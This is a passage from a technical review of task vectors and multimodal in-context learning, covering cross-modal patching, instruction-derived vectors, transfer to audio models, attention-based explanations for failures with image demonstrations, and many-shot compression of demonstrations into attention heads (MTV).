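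A user who wanted a capital would simply ask for it, but Luo and colleagues do not report how often the models answer correctly when the prompt contains the picture and a plain question. Their results therefore don't establish that patching is a better way to use these models. Patching does save computation compared with a long prompt. With 30 demonstrations made of detailed descriptions, a forward pass took 2.20 seconds, compared with 0.20 seconds for the vector and the query. Extracting the vector takes about as much computation as one run with the full prompt, but the experimenter has to do it only once.

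### Carrying a task from images to text

An appendix to the paper also reports the reverse direction. The table shows the average patching accuracy for every combination of demonstrations and query.

| Demonstrations | Query | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 34 | 65 |
| Text | Image | 31 | 51 |
| Image | Text | 25 | 42 |
| Image | Image | 20 | 31 |

Task vectors from images transfer to text. They worked better on text queries than on image queries, even though the demonstrations were also images.

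If the vectors were specific to a modality, matched combinations should score higher than crossed ones. In Idefics2, the two matched combinations average 48% and the two crossed ones 46.5%. In Mantis-Fuyu, the averages are 27% and 28%. Crossing modalities therefore barely changes the average score. This is stronger evidence for a shared representation than the comparison with prompting, which depends on how poorly the prompt performs. The results are less consistent for individual tasks. In Idefics2, the matched combinations led by 4 to 7 points on four tasks and trailed by about 4 on the other two.

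Accuracy depended much more on whether the demonstrations were text. In Idefics2, vectors from text demonstrations scored 20 points higher than those from image demonstrations on image queries, and 23 points higher on text queries. Luo and colleagues suggest that image demonstrations add a recognition step. If the model can't identify a flag's country, it can infer little about the task from a flag paired with a currency.

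Recognition remains a problem in newer models. *TwinICL* (2026), which compared matched text and image prompts, found that an accuracy gap between them could remain even when the prompt stated the task and gave no demonstrations. For GPT-5.4, adding the demonstration images without their answers widened the gap on four of five tasks, while accuracy with text stayed perfect.

If recognition is the cause, image demonstrations should work better when the text is harder to recognise than the images. Luo and colleagues tested this with descriptions such as a white ghost on a yellow background, where the answer is "Snapchat". Patching in a vector from pictures of logos produced correct answers in cases where the model sometimes named the wrong company with both kinds of prompt. They show only selected examples and report no score.

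### Vectors from the language model inside

A late-fusion model may inherit its task vectors from the language model it contains. To test this, Luo and colleagues gave the same text demonstrations to LLaVA-v1.5 and its underlying language model, Vicuna, and to Idefics2 and its underlying language model, Mistral. The vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA-v1.5 and Vicuna and 0.89 for Idefics2 and Mistral, compared with 0.58 for mismatched vectors. Training on images had barely changed how the models represented these tasks.

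They then patched the language model's vector into the vision-language model's run on a picture. LLaVA-v1.5 reached 37% accuracy with this vector, compared with 32% with its own, and Idefics2 reached 52%, compared with 51%. Nearly all of LLaVA's improvement came from the tasks on the young of animals and the flavours of foods, where its own vectors had been no better than the baseline. The language models, Vicuna and Mistral, process only text, so neither had learned to apply the task to a picture. The vision-language model must do that itself, by turning the flag into something that the later layers can use like a country's name.

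This fits the inheritance explanation well, but inheritance can't be necessary for this transfer. Mantis-Fuyu, the early-fusion model, has no separate language model to inherit from, yet its text vectors reached 31% on image queries, about the same as LLaVA's.

Later work has transferred other kinds of vectors from language models to the vision-language models built on them. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 7.3% on spatial relations and 3.3% on counting. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) uses a vector for step-by-step reasoning, which is the average change in an answer's hidden states when a worked solution comes before it. Vectors computed from the base language models on text problems raised the scores of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5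 on all three image benchmarks by 0.3 to 2.3 points.

These gains are much smaller than those in the work on capitals and currencies, partly because the task vectors there specified which task to do. Here the models already had that information, so a reasoning vector could only help them do the task better.

In the reasoning experiments, the base model's vectors also did better on average than the vision-language model's own vectors across all six benchmarks, but the evidence is weaker for images than for text. Three of the benchmarks contain no images, and on the three that do, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 61.3% with the base model's vectors and 61.4% with its own.

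### Vectors from instructions

A task vector can come from an instruction instead of demonstrations. Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 only the phrase "The capital city of the country:", extracted the vector and patched it into runs on images of flags. When scoring ignored capitalization, vectors from instructions did about as well as vectors from five demonstrations. Under what appears to be the main experiment's stricter scoring, the instruction vectors averaged 39%, compared with 51% for demonstrations.

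The average of the two vectors did better than either:

v = (v(instruction) + v(demonstrations)) / 2

It improved on the five-demonstration vector by 18% (apparently percentage points) and varied less with the choice of demonstrations. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task without the bias of particular examples, while the demonstrations clarify the format of the answer.

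Vectors from a single instruction are sensitive to wording. Swapping two neighbouring letters in the instructions lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 39% to 37%. But accuracy on currencies fell from 22% to 7% and on flavours from 29% to 13%, while accuracy on capitals rose from 58% to 65%. Averaging over several wordings would probably give a more reliable vector.

Combining the two vectors helps, which suggests they don't contain quite the same information. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues examined this in text-only models in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They extended Todd and colleagues' causal mediation method to instructions, replacing the shuffled demonstrations with text of similar length that doesn't describe the task. They compared the 20 attention heads with the largest effects for instructions with the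 top 20 for demonstrations. Only seven heads appeared in both lists in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention. A stronger intervention can't explain the result in Idefics2, because the average of two vectors is never longer than the longer of the two. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and demonstrations produce partly overlapping mechanisms but no common task representation. Luo and colleagues conclude that the representation is shared, because the vectors are similar and patching succeeds. Both can be right if different attention heads write partly similar information into the same hidden state.

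### How much is shared?

Successful transfer doesn't require the two vectors to be the same. Luo and colleagues do not report the cosine similarity between vectors from text and from image demonstrations, but a later study measured it for emotions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared emotion vectors extracted from text with those extracted from photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, their similarity was only about 0.25, yet adding the text vectors at the image tokens made the model favour the matching emotion almost as strongly as the image vectors did. The result also held in InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. Apparently, two vectors can differ in most directions and still match in the ones that affect the answer.

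The experiments on capitals and the other five tasks also test a narrower range of prompts than the word "shared" suggests, because the text and image prompts differ only in their inputs. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the template and the language instead, using text-only models. They extracted function vectors for relations such as "opposite of" from open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. The open-question and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular.

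The vectors also encoded the format of the prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, given the query "salty", the vector for opposites from English prompts made "sweet" more likely. The vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts favoured an opening bracket. Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that represent the relation consistently across formats. In each of the four models, none of the top five such heads was among the five with the largest causal effects. Vectors built from these consistent heads transferred more evenly but had weaker effects.

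These findings are consistent with the transfer to images, because a whole hidden state includes the output of both kinds of head and the format stays the same between text and images. But they suggest that a vector from text demonstrations might not work on images if the answers were in another language or the question were multiple-choice.

It is also unclear how much of the task the vector specifies, and it may mainly encode the type of answer. If the capitals vector encoded only "name a city", the model would probably still answer "Rome" when given the Italian flag, since no other city is as closely associated with Italy. Similarly, "name a currency" and the Italian flag lead to the euro, and "name a colour" and a carrot lead to orange. Text and images can still share a type of answer, but it is less specific than the relation that the demonstrations define.

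This reading is plausible partly because many of the words decoded from the vectors were types or examples of answers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified linear model, in which part of the task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrated answers. A blend of Athens, Tokyo and Lima would suggest capital cities without containing any rule for finding a country's capital.

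Luo and colleagues could run a clearer test by comparing two tasks with the same type of answer, such as "capital" and "largest city", or the colour of a man's shirt and the colour of his trousers. Hendel and colleagues ran a similar test in text, using the first and last letters of a list, and the output mostly followed the vector. The spatial relations that Fu and colleagues studied also share a type of answer, but even ordinary demonstrations barely helped there, so those results can't answer the question.

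Luo and colleagues patched in vectors for instructions that conflicted with the one in the prompt. Idefics2 attempted the new task in 36 to 65% of cases, depending on the kind of task, compared with 6 to 49% when the new instruction was in the system prompt.

The choice of tasks and models also limits the conclusions. All six main tasks have short answers, and only the first token is scored, so a model can get credit for *Canis* without completing *Canis lupus*. The three models date from 2023 and 2024. The later experiments with Qwen and InternVL models show that text-derived directions still influence image processing, but they concern reasoning, emotions or visual skills. None repeats the original test, in which a vector from text demonstrations is the model's only information about which task to perform on an image.

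### Transfer to sound

Text-derived vectors also work in models that take sound and text, which have a similar structure, with an audio encoder feeding a language model. Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Hidden States*, tested four such models on spoken maths and science problems. For each of 100 maths problems, they subtracted the hidden state after a plain prompt from the hidden state after the same prompt with a cue to reason step by step, then averaged the differences to get a reasoning vector. Adding a vector computed from written problems raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points over using the cue alone, and adding one computed from spoken problems raised it by 1.4 points.

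One of the models almost reached the best accuracy with ten written problems but needed about 40 spoken ones. Text seems to give a cleaner vector than sound, much as it did for images. However, the gains are modest, and the prompt already stated the task, as it did with the vision-language models.

Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, come closer to inducing a task with a vector alone. They paired recordings with instructions to transcribe them and with instructions for other tasks, and subtracted the average hidden states:

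v = mean(transcription instructions) − mean(other instructions)

Both averages use the same recordings, so what the speakers say should cancel out. Baroudi and colleagues then ran each model on a new recording with no instruction and added v at one layer. Phi-4-Multimodal got 2.1% of the words wrong on clean English recordings, slightly fewer than the 2.3% with a written instruction. Qwen2-Audio made about twice as many errors with the vector as with the instruction (6.0% against 2.9%).

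Transcription requires a long output, while the answers in the image experiments were only a word or two, so the result addresses one limitation of those experiments. The recordings were present when the experimenters extracted the vector, so this isn't a pure case of transfer from text. The vector also left out part of the task. Both models often transcribed a recording correctly but kept writing after it had ended. They did this less when the prompt also contained the instruction.

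Demonstrations may be a worse source of such vectors than instructions. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested six audio-language models with demonstrations that included sound. The demonstrations made the models follow the required output format more often but didn't improve their performance on the speech tasks. A vector extracted from those prompts might encode little more than the format.

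## Why a task inferred from images may not reach the query

Text demonstrations often fail when the query is an image, even though patching in a vector from the same demonstrations works. Image demonstrations can fail too. Wang and Li try to locate the failure by splitting in-context learning into two steps, either of which can cause a wrong answer. In task-mapping construction, the model infers from the demonstrations how inputs relate to answers. In task-mapping transfer, it applies that relation to the query.

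### The odd one out

Suppose a picture shows several blue circles, one grey circle and one blue star, and the model has to name the odd one out. Without demonstrations, "grey" and "star" are equally good answers. The model should say "grey" if the answers in the demonstrations are colours, such as "green", "red", "black" and "pink", and "star" if they are shapes. Wang and Li built 2,000 such problems, half about colour and half about shape, and wrote a text version of each in which a sentence describes the objects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

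| Model | Text, no demonstrations | Text, four | Images, no demonstrations | Images, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 88.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

A model that always finds an odd object but guesses which feature matters would score 50%. Without demonstrations, all four models scored at or below that level, and they did about as well on images as on text. With four demonstrations, they scored higher on text than on images, by 25 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 18 for Gemma-3-12B. The gap was smaller for the larger model in each family, at 4 points for Qwen and 11 for Gemma. Part of the narrowing in the Qwen family occurred because the 32B model scored 8 points lower on text than the 7B model.

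With images, the models more often named the wrong feature, such as "star" when the demonstrations called for a colour. They also more often named the right feature of the wrong object, such as "square" instead of "star".

The answers "green, red, black, pink" are the same in both versions, and they show that color is the relevant feature even without the demonstration images. Trouble reading those images therefore can't fully explain the gap. The models often failed to apply the clue in these text answers to a picture.

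### What attends to what, and when

In each demonstration, Wang and Li measured attention from the answer to three parts of the picture: the object the answer describes, the other odd object, and everything else. Attention to the described object peaked in the middle layers and then spread out again. The peak appeared whether or not the model answered the query correctly, so Wang and Li conclude that the models can construct the mapping even when they fail to use it.

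The query's last token, by contrast, hardly attends to these answers and objects until the late layers. Wang and Li found the same pattern with 50 questions about more realistic images, in which they marked the relevant regions by hand. In Gemma-3-12B, attention from the answers to the right regions was between 0.02 and 0.05 in layers 11 to 23, several times the level for other regions. From about layer 30 it was 0.0015, less than the 0.0032 for irrelevant regions. Attention from the last token rose about tenfold, but only from layer 29. By the time the last token draws on the demonstrations, their answers no longer attend more to the right regions than to others.

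This timing doesn't prove that the mapping is lost. Information that an answer token took from its picture in layer 15 may still be in its hidden state in layer 30, when the token has stopped attending to that picture. The middle-layer focus is also weak evidence of a mapping, because the word "grey" would probably attend to a grey object even in an ordinary caption. The rule that colour matters comes from comparing several demonstrations, and a map of attention from one answer to one picture cannot show that comparison.

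Wang and Li also tested the role of attention by making it uniform over image tokens. With four image demonstrations, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 78.5% to 52.2% for the 32B model, and from 72.9% to 50.6% for Gemma-3-12B. These scores are near the level without demonstrations. Gemma-3-27B fell from 78.6% to 0.0%. Random guessing among the 14 possible colours and shapes would score about 7%, so the intervention may have broken that model's output altogether.

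The baselines are also inconsistent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B starts from 69.1% here and from 63.6% in the comparison with text, although the scores without demonstrations are the same in both. The drops are much larger than this discrepancy, so attention to images clearly matters. But Wang and Li do not say whether they also blurred the query image, which would hurt any visual task. They also report no comparison between the middle layers and other layers, which their explanation would need.

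### Redirecting the query's attention

If the last token draws on the demonstrations too late, giving it the earlier attention pattern should help. Mapping-Guided Inference does this in three steps.

1. For each layer, compute how concentrated the attention from the demonstrations' answers to their images is, using the entropy H(p) = −Σ p log p. Entropy is low when a few patches get most of the attention. Choose the layer with the lowest total.
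2. In that layer, mark the patches that receive more than 1.5 times the average attention.
3. In later layers, multiply the query's attention to the marked patches by a factor λ, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.

For example, if four patches each have a weight of 0.25 and one of them is marked, λ = 2 changes its weight to 0.4 and the others to 0.2. (The method's main formula adds the earlier pattern instead, but Wang and Li found that addition worked less well and used multiplication in practice.)

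They tested the method on the odd-one-out task, on OK-VQA, and on two tasks in the format of TrueMICL. OK-VQA's questions about photographs require outside knowledge. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, designed TrueMICL so that a model needs the demonstration images to answer. In its clock task, the answer might be the product of the two numbers that the hands point to. In its operator task, the model must work out whether the question mark in "2 ? 9" stands for plus, minus or times.

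Mapping-Guided Inference improved accuracy by 0 to 1.1 points across four models and four tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 69.1% to 70.2% on the odd-one-out task, from 63.4% to 64.5% on clocks, from 77.6% to 77.9% on operators and from 48.1% to 48.2% on OK-VQA. The first three test sets have 290 queries each, so a gain of 0.3 points is one query. When Wang and Li varied λ from 1, which changes nothing, to 5, accuracy on the odd-one-out task moved between 67.9% and 69.0% with no clear trend. The method also roughly doubles the time per query.

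Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, tried the method on Qwen3-VL-8B and found no benefit, with average accuracy over 11 tasks at 62.3% either way. They also got 62.3% with DARA, a method from Chen and colleagues that trains roughly a hundred numbers to rescale attention to the images. Chen and colleagues had reported gains of up to 10% with other models. *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes another imbalance, in which attention collapses onto the first demonstration image, and trains the model to spread attention more evenly.

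The evidence that transfer is the bottleneck is therefore mostly correlational. The failure of this fix doesn't refute the idea, though, because extra attention to the grey circle in a demonstration gives the last token more information about the circle, but not necessarily the rule that colour matters. Patching in a task vector would deliver the rule more directly.

### Captions, instructions and thinking

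The odd-one-out task is a single scenario, whereas *TwinICL* covers 38 tasks, all based on rows of simple shapes. A hidden rule might be to name the second shape, reverse the row or count the distinct shapes. The row appears either as a list of names or as a picture. With 16 demonstrations, six open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families scored 12 to 29 points lower with pictures than with text, with an average gap of 20 points. More demonstrations did not reliably narrow the gap. For Gemma 4 31B, it grew from 11 points with two demonstrations to 29 with 16, because accuracy rose much faster with text.

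The experiments then tested three remedies on five tasks with large gaps. The first added an accurate caption after every picture. The second added a meta-instruction, which told the model to learn the task from the demonstrations but did not state the rule. The third used the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 16 demonstrations.

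| Input | Remedies | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | None | 59.4 | 38.2 |
| Pictures | Captions | 74.2 | 61.8 |
| Pictures | Meta-instruction | 73.6 | 34.2 |
| Pictures | Thinking | 98.6 | 26.6 |
| Pictures | Meta-instruction and thinking | 99.0 | 61.8 |
| Pictures | All three | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Text | None | 67.8 | 64.8 |
| Text | Meta-instruction and thinking | 100.0 | 94.6 |

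The two models seem to fail for different reasons. GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect when allowed to think, so it could recognise the shapes and find the rule. It struggled when it had to answer immediately, and about as much with text as with pictures. For Qwen3.5, captions alone brought accuracy on pictures to within three points of its accuracy on text, which suggests that it had trouble recognising the shapes in the pictures. Thinking alone made Qwen3.5 worse, but thinking combined with the meta-instruction made it much better. These interactions may not hold elsewhere, since the test used only five tasks, selected for their large gaps, and one draw of demonstrations.

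Qwen3.5 answered only 45.4% of picture queries correctly when the rule was stated in words without examples. Adding 16 solved examples raised this to 70.4%. The effect was largest for reversing a row of seven shapes, where accuracy rose from 32% to 93%, and it was also 93% with the examples and no stated rule. Solved examples evidently supply something besides the rule, perhaps the order in which to read the picture or the expected form of the answer.

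Recognition matters less when the pictures are simpler. On two TrueMICL tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B scored close to 100% when Shabtay and colleagues had it transcribe the images into text before answering. When it answered directly from the images, it scored 78.3% with a task-specific question, such as one asking for the result of the blue number and the red number, and 44.8% with a generic instruction to follow the demonstrations. The model could recognize what it needed in the images and infer the rule from text, but it often failed to do both in one pass over the images. This supports Wang and Li's general explanation, but doesn't establish their account of the layers.

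### Do image demonstrations teach a task or a format?

Some researchers doubt that models learn much from image demonstrations. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023) found that the images in the demonstrations barely affected performance, while the text mattered much more. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) studied seven models on image captioning and found that they attended mainly to the text.

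In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that OpenFlamingo's accuracy on questions about photographs rose steadily with demonstrations from the same dataset as the queries, but often rose little or not at all with demonstrations from a different dataset. They attribute this difference to the answer format. An answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly, so demonstrations from the same dataset could help by teaching the model to write one word instead of two. The number and choice of demonstrations also had little effect on newer models with up to 72 billion parameters, even when the demonstrations included worked reasoning. VLM-R1, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 82.5% on one dataset with a single demonstration and 81.1% with eight.

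Much of this evidence comes from questions that already specify the task, such as "What is this surf trick called?", so demonstrations can add little except a format. Chen and colleagues call this task recognition, where the model only has to identify a task it knows from training. In task learning, it has to learn a new relation between inputs and answers, as with the clocks.

For tasks like the clock task, there is good evidence that models use the demonstration images. Shabtay and colleagues shuffled the images among the demonstrations on five TrueMICL tasks, which kept the format and the set of answers but broke the pairing between images and answers. With four demonstrations, shuffling lowered the accuracy of the original Qwen3-VL-8B from 66.6% to 36.1%, close to the 32.4% it scored with no demonstrations. Nearly all of the benefit of the demonstrations therefore depended on pairing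 each image with its own answer.

Wang, Wu and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) that demonstrations can matter even when the question fully specifies the task. Shown a peacock edited to have three legs, a model often answers "2" because birds normally have two. The demonstrations are pictures of other animals, such as a five-legged dog, each labelled with the number of legs visible. The study has four more tasks (the colour of an animal, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces and the relation between two objects) and 1,160 images, 650 of them ordinary and 510 that conflict with training priors.

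The demonstrations seem to teach more than the format, which should help on both groups of images. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on the conflicting images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32B model gained 15.1 points on the conflicting images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Ordinary images left less room for improvement, since the 32B model already scored 86.9% on them, but that can't fully explain the difference, because on animal colours the model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary images while rising from 70.0% to 96.7% on conflicting ones.

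Tests with other demonstrations make the format explanation even less likely. On leg counting, the 32B model scored 32.1% without demonstrations and 54.4% with sixteen. It scored 28.4% when the demonstration images were replaced with blanks, and 34.6% when the demonstrations were about animal colours. Demonstrations of counting plain shapes gave 43.5%, about half the full gain, although they contained no unusual animals. The model seems to have learned to count what is in the picture, not merely that strange numbers of legs are common in this test.

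Model size may explain some of the disagreement. On a simpler version of the tasks with abstract shapes, 32 demonstrations with shuffled answers lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B from 81.1% to 57.5%. The 2B model's accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 63.4%, so it was hardly using the answers in the demonstrations.

These results show that demonstrations change how a model does a task, but not that it can infer an unknown one, because the question about the peacock already asks for the number of legs. A variant partly hides the task by asking for the colour of "the target shape" without revealing that the target is always the circle. Sixteen demonstrations raised the 32B model's accuracy on this variant from 52.5% to 84.5%. But when the question asked for the shape of a target that was always the red object, accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 64.2%. Demonstrations also did not reliably help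 the model count between 8 and 16 shapes, which suggests that they can help a model use an ability it already has but cannot give it a new one.

Shabtay and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to a lack of training on examples in which only the demonstrations reveal the rule. They fine-tuned three models on 23,578 such examples, and average accuracy on the 11 tasks rose by 8.1 to 18.0 points. The gain was much smaller when the training examples stated the rule. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5-13B with the new examples added to its original training mix, which raised its TrueMICL score from 18.9% to 39.7%. Adding an equal number of ordinary multi-image conversations instead raised it only to 21.5%, so training on several images at once is not enough.

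### Consequences for vectors taken from images

The results of *TwinICL*, of Wang and Li, and of Wang, Wu and colleagues affect where to look for a task vector, although none of them extracted one. If the last token gathers little from the demonstrations before the late layers, a vector taken from it in the middle layers could be weak even if the demonstrations' answer tokens hold useful information. Middle-layer vectors from images worked to some extent in Idefics2, so the location probably has to be found separately for each model.

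The extraction prompts matter too. If a model sometimes treats a colour task as a shape task, a task vector averaged over its runs will mix the two. An experimenter could keep only the runs with correct answers, or have the model transcribe the images and extract the vector from the transcriptions. Transcription fits Luo and colleagues' finding that vectors from text demonstrations work better on images than vectors from image demonstrations do.

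Patching in a task vector can't make up for misread shapes. Qwen3.5 did poorly on pictures even when the rule was stated, and a vector that contained only the rule would probably work no better than stating it. A vector from solved examples might work better if it also captured whatever else those examples provide.

It would also be useful to test whether a vector from image demonstrations encodes the task or just the format, by extracting a second vector from the same demonstrations with the images shuffled among the answers. If both vectors work equally well, the relation between images and answers contributes nothing. The test needs a task like the clocks, where the answers alone don't reveal the rule. The odd-one-out task is unsuitable because its answers would still all be colours after shuffling.

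## Compressing hundreds of multimodal examples into attention heads

A task vector takes up no room in the prompt, so even an imperfect one has a practical advantage over the demonstrations it came from. In *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Mitra and colleagues used this advantage to give models hundreds of demonstrations, more than the models could have processed at once. They call the method Multimodal Task Vectors (MTV).

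Qwen-VL, one of the four models tested, uses 256 tokens per image and accepts at most 8,192 tokens, so 32 images fill the prompt and leave no room for questions or answers. The images for 400 demonstrations would need 102,400 tokens, 12.5 times the limit. Idefics2 uses only 64 tokens per image and VILA-1.5 uses 144, but 400 images would still need 25,600 and 57,600 tokens, which exceed the same 8,192-token limit. In practice, memory ran out first, and Qwen-VL could process at most 25 demonstrations on a 48-gigabyte GPU.

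### What longer prompts have changed

Context limits have grown a lot since then. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a limit of 256K tokens. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), Qwen3-VL turns an 896 by 896 pixel image into 784 tokens, so 400 such images take 313,600 tokens and exceed the limit. At half the width and height, they take 78,400 tokens and fit. For commercial models, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives limits of a million tokens and 600 images per request, and OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images.

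In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) gave closed models up to almost 2,000 image examples and got substantially better results on every dataset than with fewer than 100. The open models they tested, including Llama 3.2-Vision, did not benefit from examples.

A long prompt still adds to the cost of every query. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so 102,400 tokens of demonstrations cost 82 cents per query. Reusing demonstrations that the provider has already processed and stored costs about 2 cents. Users can also put several queries after the same demonstrations, as Jiang and colleagues did with up to 50 queries. MTV cannot be used with these models because it requires access to the network's activations.

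With an open model, the constraints are memory and time. For every token, a transformer stores a key and a value in each layer so that later tokens can attend to it. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, that is 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers per token, so 102,400 tokens need about 27 billion numbers, or 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Many newer models share keys and values among heads, so they store several times less, but each new token still attends to all of it. *Parallel In-context Learning for Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that going from 0 to 32 demonstrations made a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model more accurate but much slower.

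### The algorithm

One of the test datasets, VizWiz, contains photographs taken by blind people and their questions about them. Huang, Mitra and colleagues make a vector for this task as follows.

1. They build 100 prompts, each with four randomly chosen demonstrations (a photograph, a question and its answer) and a fifth photograph with an unanswered question. They run the model on each prompt, record every attention head's output at the last token and average it over the 100 runs.
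2. They take 100 other labelled examples in the format of the final task, which here means a photograph and a question without demonstrations. On these, they learn which heads to overwrite with their averages, using REINFORCE as in the search on MAE-VQGAN.
3. To answer a new question, they run the model without demonstrations and replace the outputs of the chosen heads with the averages.

If z(l, t) is the output of head l in run t, the average from the first step is

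μ(l) = (1/T) Σₜ z(l, t), with T = 100

No single run contains more than four demonstrations, so the context limit never applies, yet the averages draw on 400.

In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each head outputs 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. The averages for all 1,024 heads total 131,072 numbers. The final vector contains only the averages for the chosen heads, so it would have 6,400 numbers if the search chose 50 heads.

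The search is much smaller than the one on MAE-VQGAN. It changes only the last token, so it has one on-off switch per head. For each of the 100 examples, it draws 32 sets of heads, runs the model with each set overwritten, and scores the first token of the answer. This takes 3,200 runs, compared with 192,000 for MAE-VQGAN. The final set of heads is drawn at random from the learned probabilities, so drawing again would give a different set unless these are close to 0 or 1. *Where and What Matters* (2025) later proposed another way to choose both the heads and the values to insert.

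### Why find the values and the heads separately

The first step needs prompts with demonstrations because the task information comes from them. The final task may have no demonstrations, or a different number, and a head that matters in a four-shot prompt may not be a good one to overwrite in a zero-shot prompt. Overwriting a head also erases whatever it had computed about the new photograph. The second step therefore tests each set of heads under the conditions in which the vector will be used. Because the two steps are separate, an experimenter can also add demonstrations to the averages without adding computation to the search.

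Huang, Mitra and colleagues credit this separation for MTV's advantage over older methods. On VizWiz with Qwen-VL, MTV scored 45.6%, compared with 36.4% for a function vector and 37.0% for an adaptation of Hojel and colleagues' visual task vectors. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the separation. Huang, Mitra and colleagues added the function vector at a fixed layer without checking whether another worked better. Their adaptation of visual task vectors used one-shot prompts throughout, with only 10 prompts for the averages and 10 iterations for the search. Hojel and colleagues' original method, which used 100 prompts and a query without an example, was closer to MTV than this adaptation.

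### Results on questions about photographs

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on VizWiz and on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. Mantis here is a late-fusion model built on LLaMA 3, unlike Mantis-Fuyu.

| Model | Dataset | No demonstrations | Four | Eight | MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | VizWiz | 35.2 | 42.0 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| Idefics2 | VizWiz | 31.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 52.5 |
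| VILA-1.5 | VizWiz | 28.0 | 39.3 | 44.2 | 55.2 |
| Mantis | VizWiz | 36.3 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-VL | OK-VQA | 58.6 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Idefics2 | OK-VQA | 52.4 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| VILA-1.5 | OK-VQA | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| Mantis | OK-VQA | 51.7 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

MTV scored higher than eight-shot prompting in every case, but it only matched four-shot prompting on OK-VQA with Qwen-VL. For Mantis on VizWiz, demonstrations in the prompt lowered accuracy while a vector from the same kind of prompt raised it, similar to the results of the cross-modal experiments.

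The gains over the bare query are much larger on VizWiz (10 to 27 points) than on OK-VQA (1 to 8). A likely reason is that VizWiz has more conventions to learn. Some of its photographs don't show what the question asks about, and the correct answer is then "unanswerable". Every method received an instruction to use this word when necessary, but examples can also show how often it is needed. Huang, Mitra and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from this word. OK-VQA questions each require a different fact, which 400 examples about other facts can't supply.

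Qwen-VL can also take far more than eight demonstrations. With 16 in the prompt, it scored 46.9% on VizWiz, higher than the vector's score in the table above. The next table compares prompts with vectors made from prompts of the same length.

| Demonstrations per prompt | In the prompt | Vector from 100 prompts | Vector from 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| 8 | 44.3 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
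| 20 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| 25 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 51.4 |

At every prompt length, the vector from 100 prompts scored 3 to 7 points higher than a single prompt. Longer prompts helped the vector more than additional prompts did. With 800 examples in total, the vector from 100 prompts of eight examples scored 50.4%, and the vector from 200 prompts of four scored 48.3%.

Huang, Mitra and colleagues take the drop from 56.4% to 51.4% in the last row as a sign of saturation, but saturation would only stop further gains and wouldn't explain a five-point loss. An average over 200 runs should also be almost the same as an average over 100. A more likely cause seems to be the head search, which uses random draws in both its training and its final choice.

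### How much comes from choosing the heads

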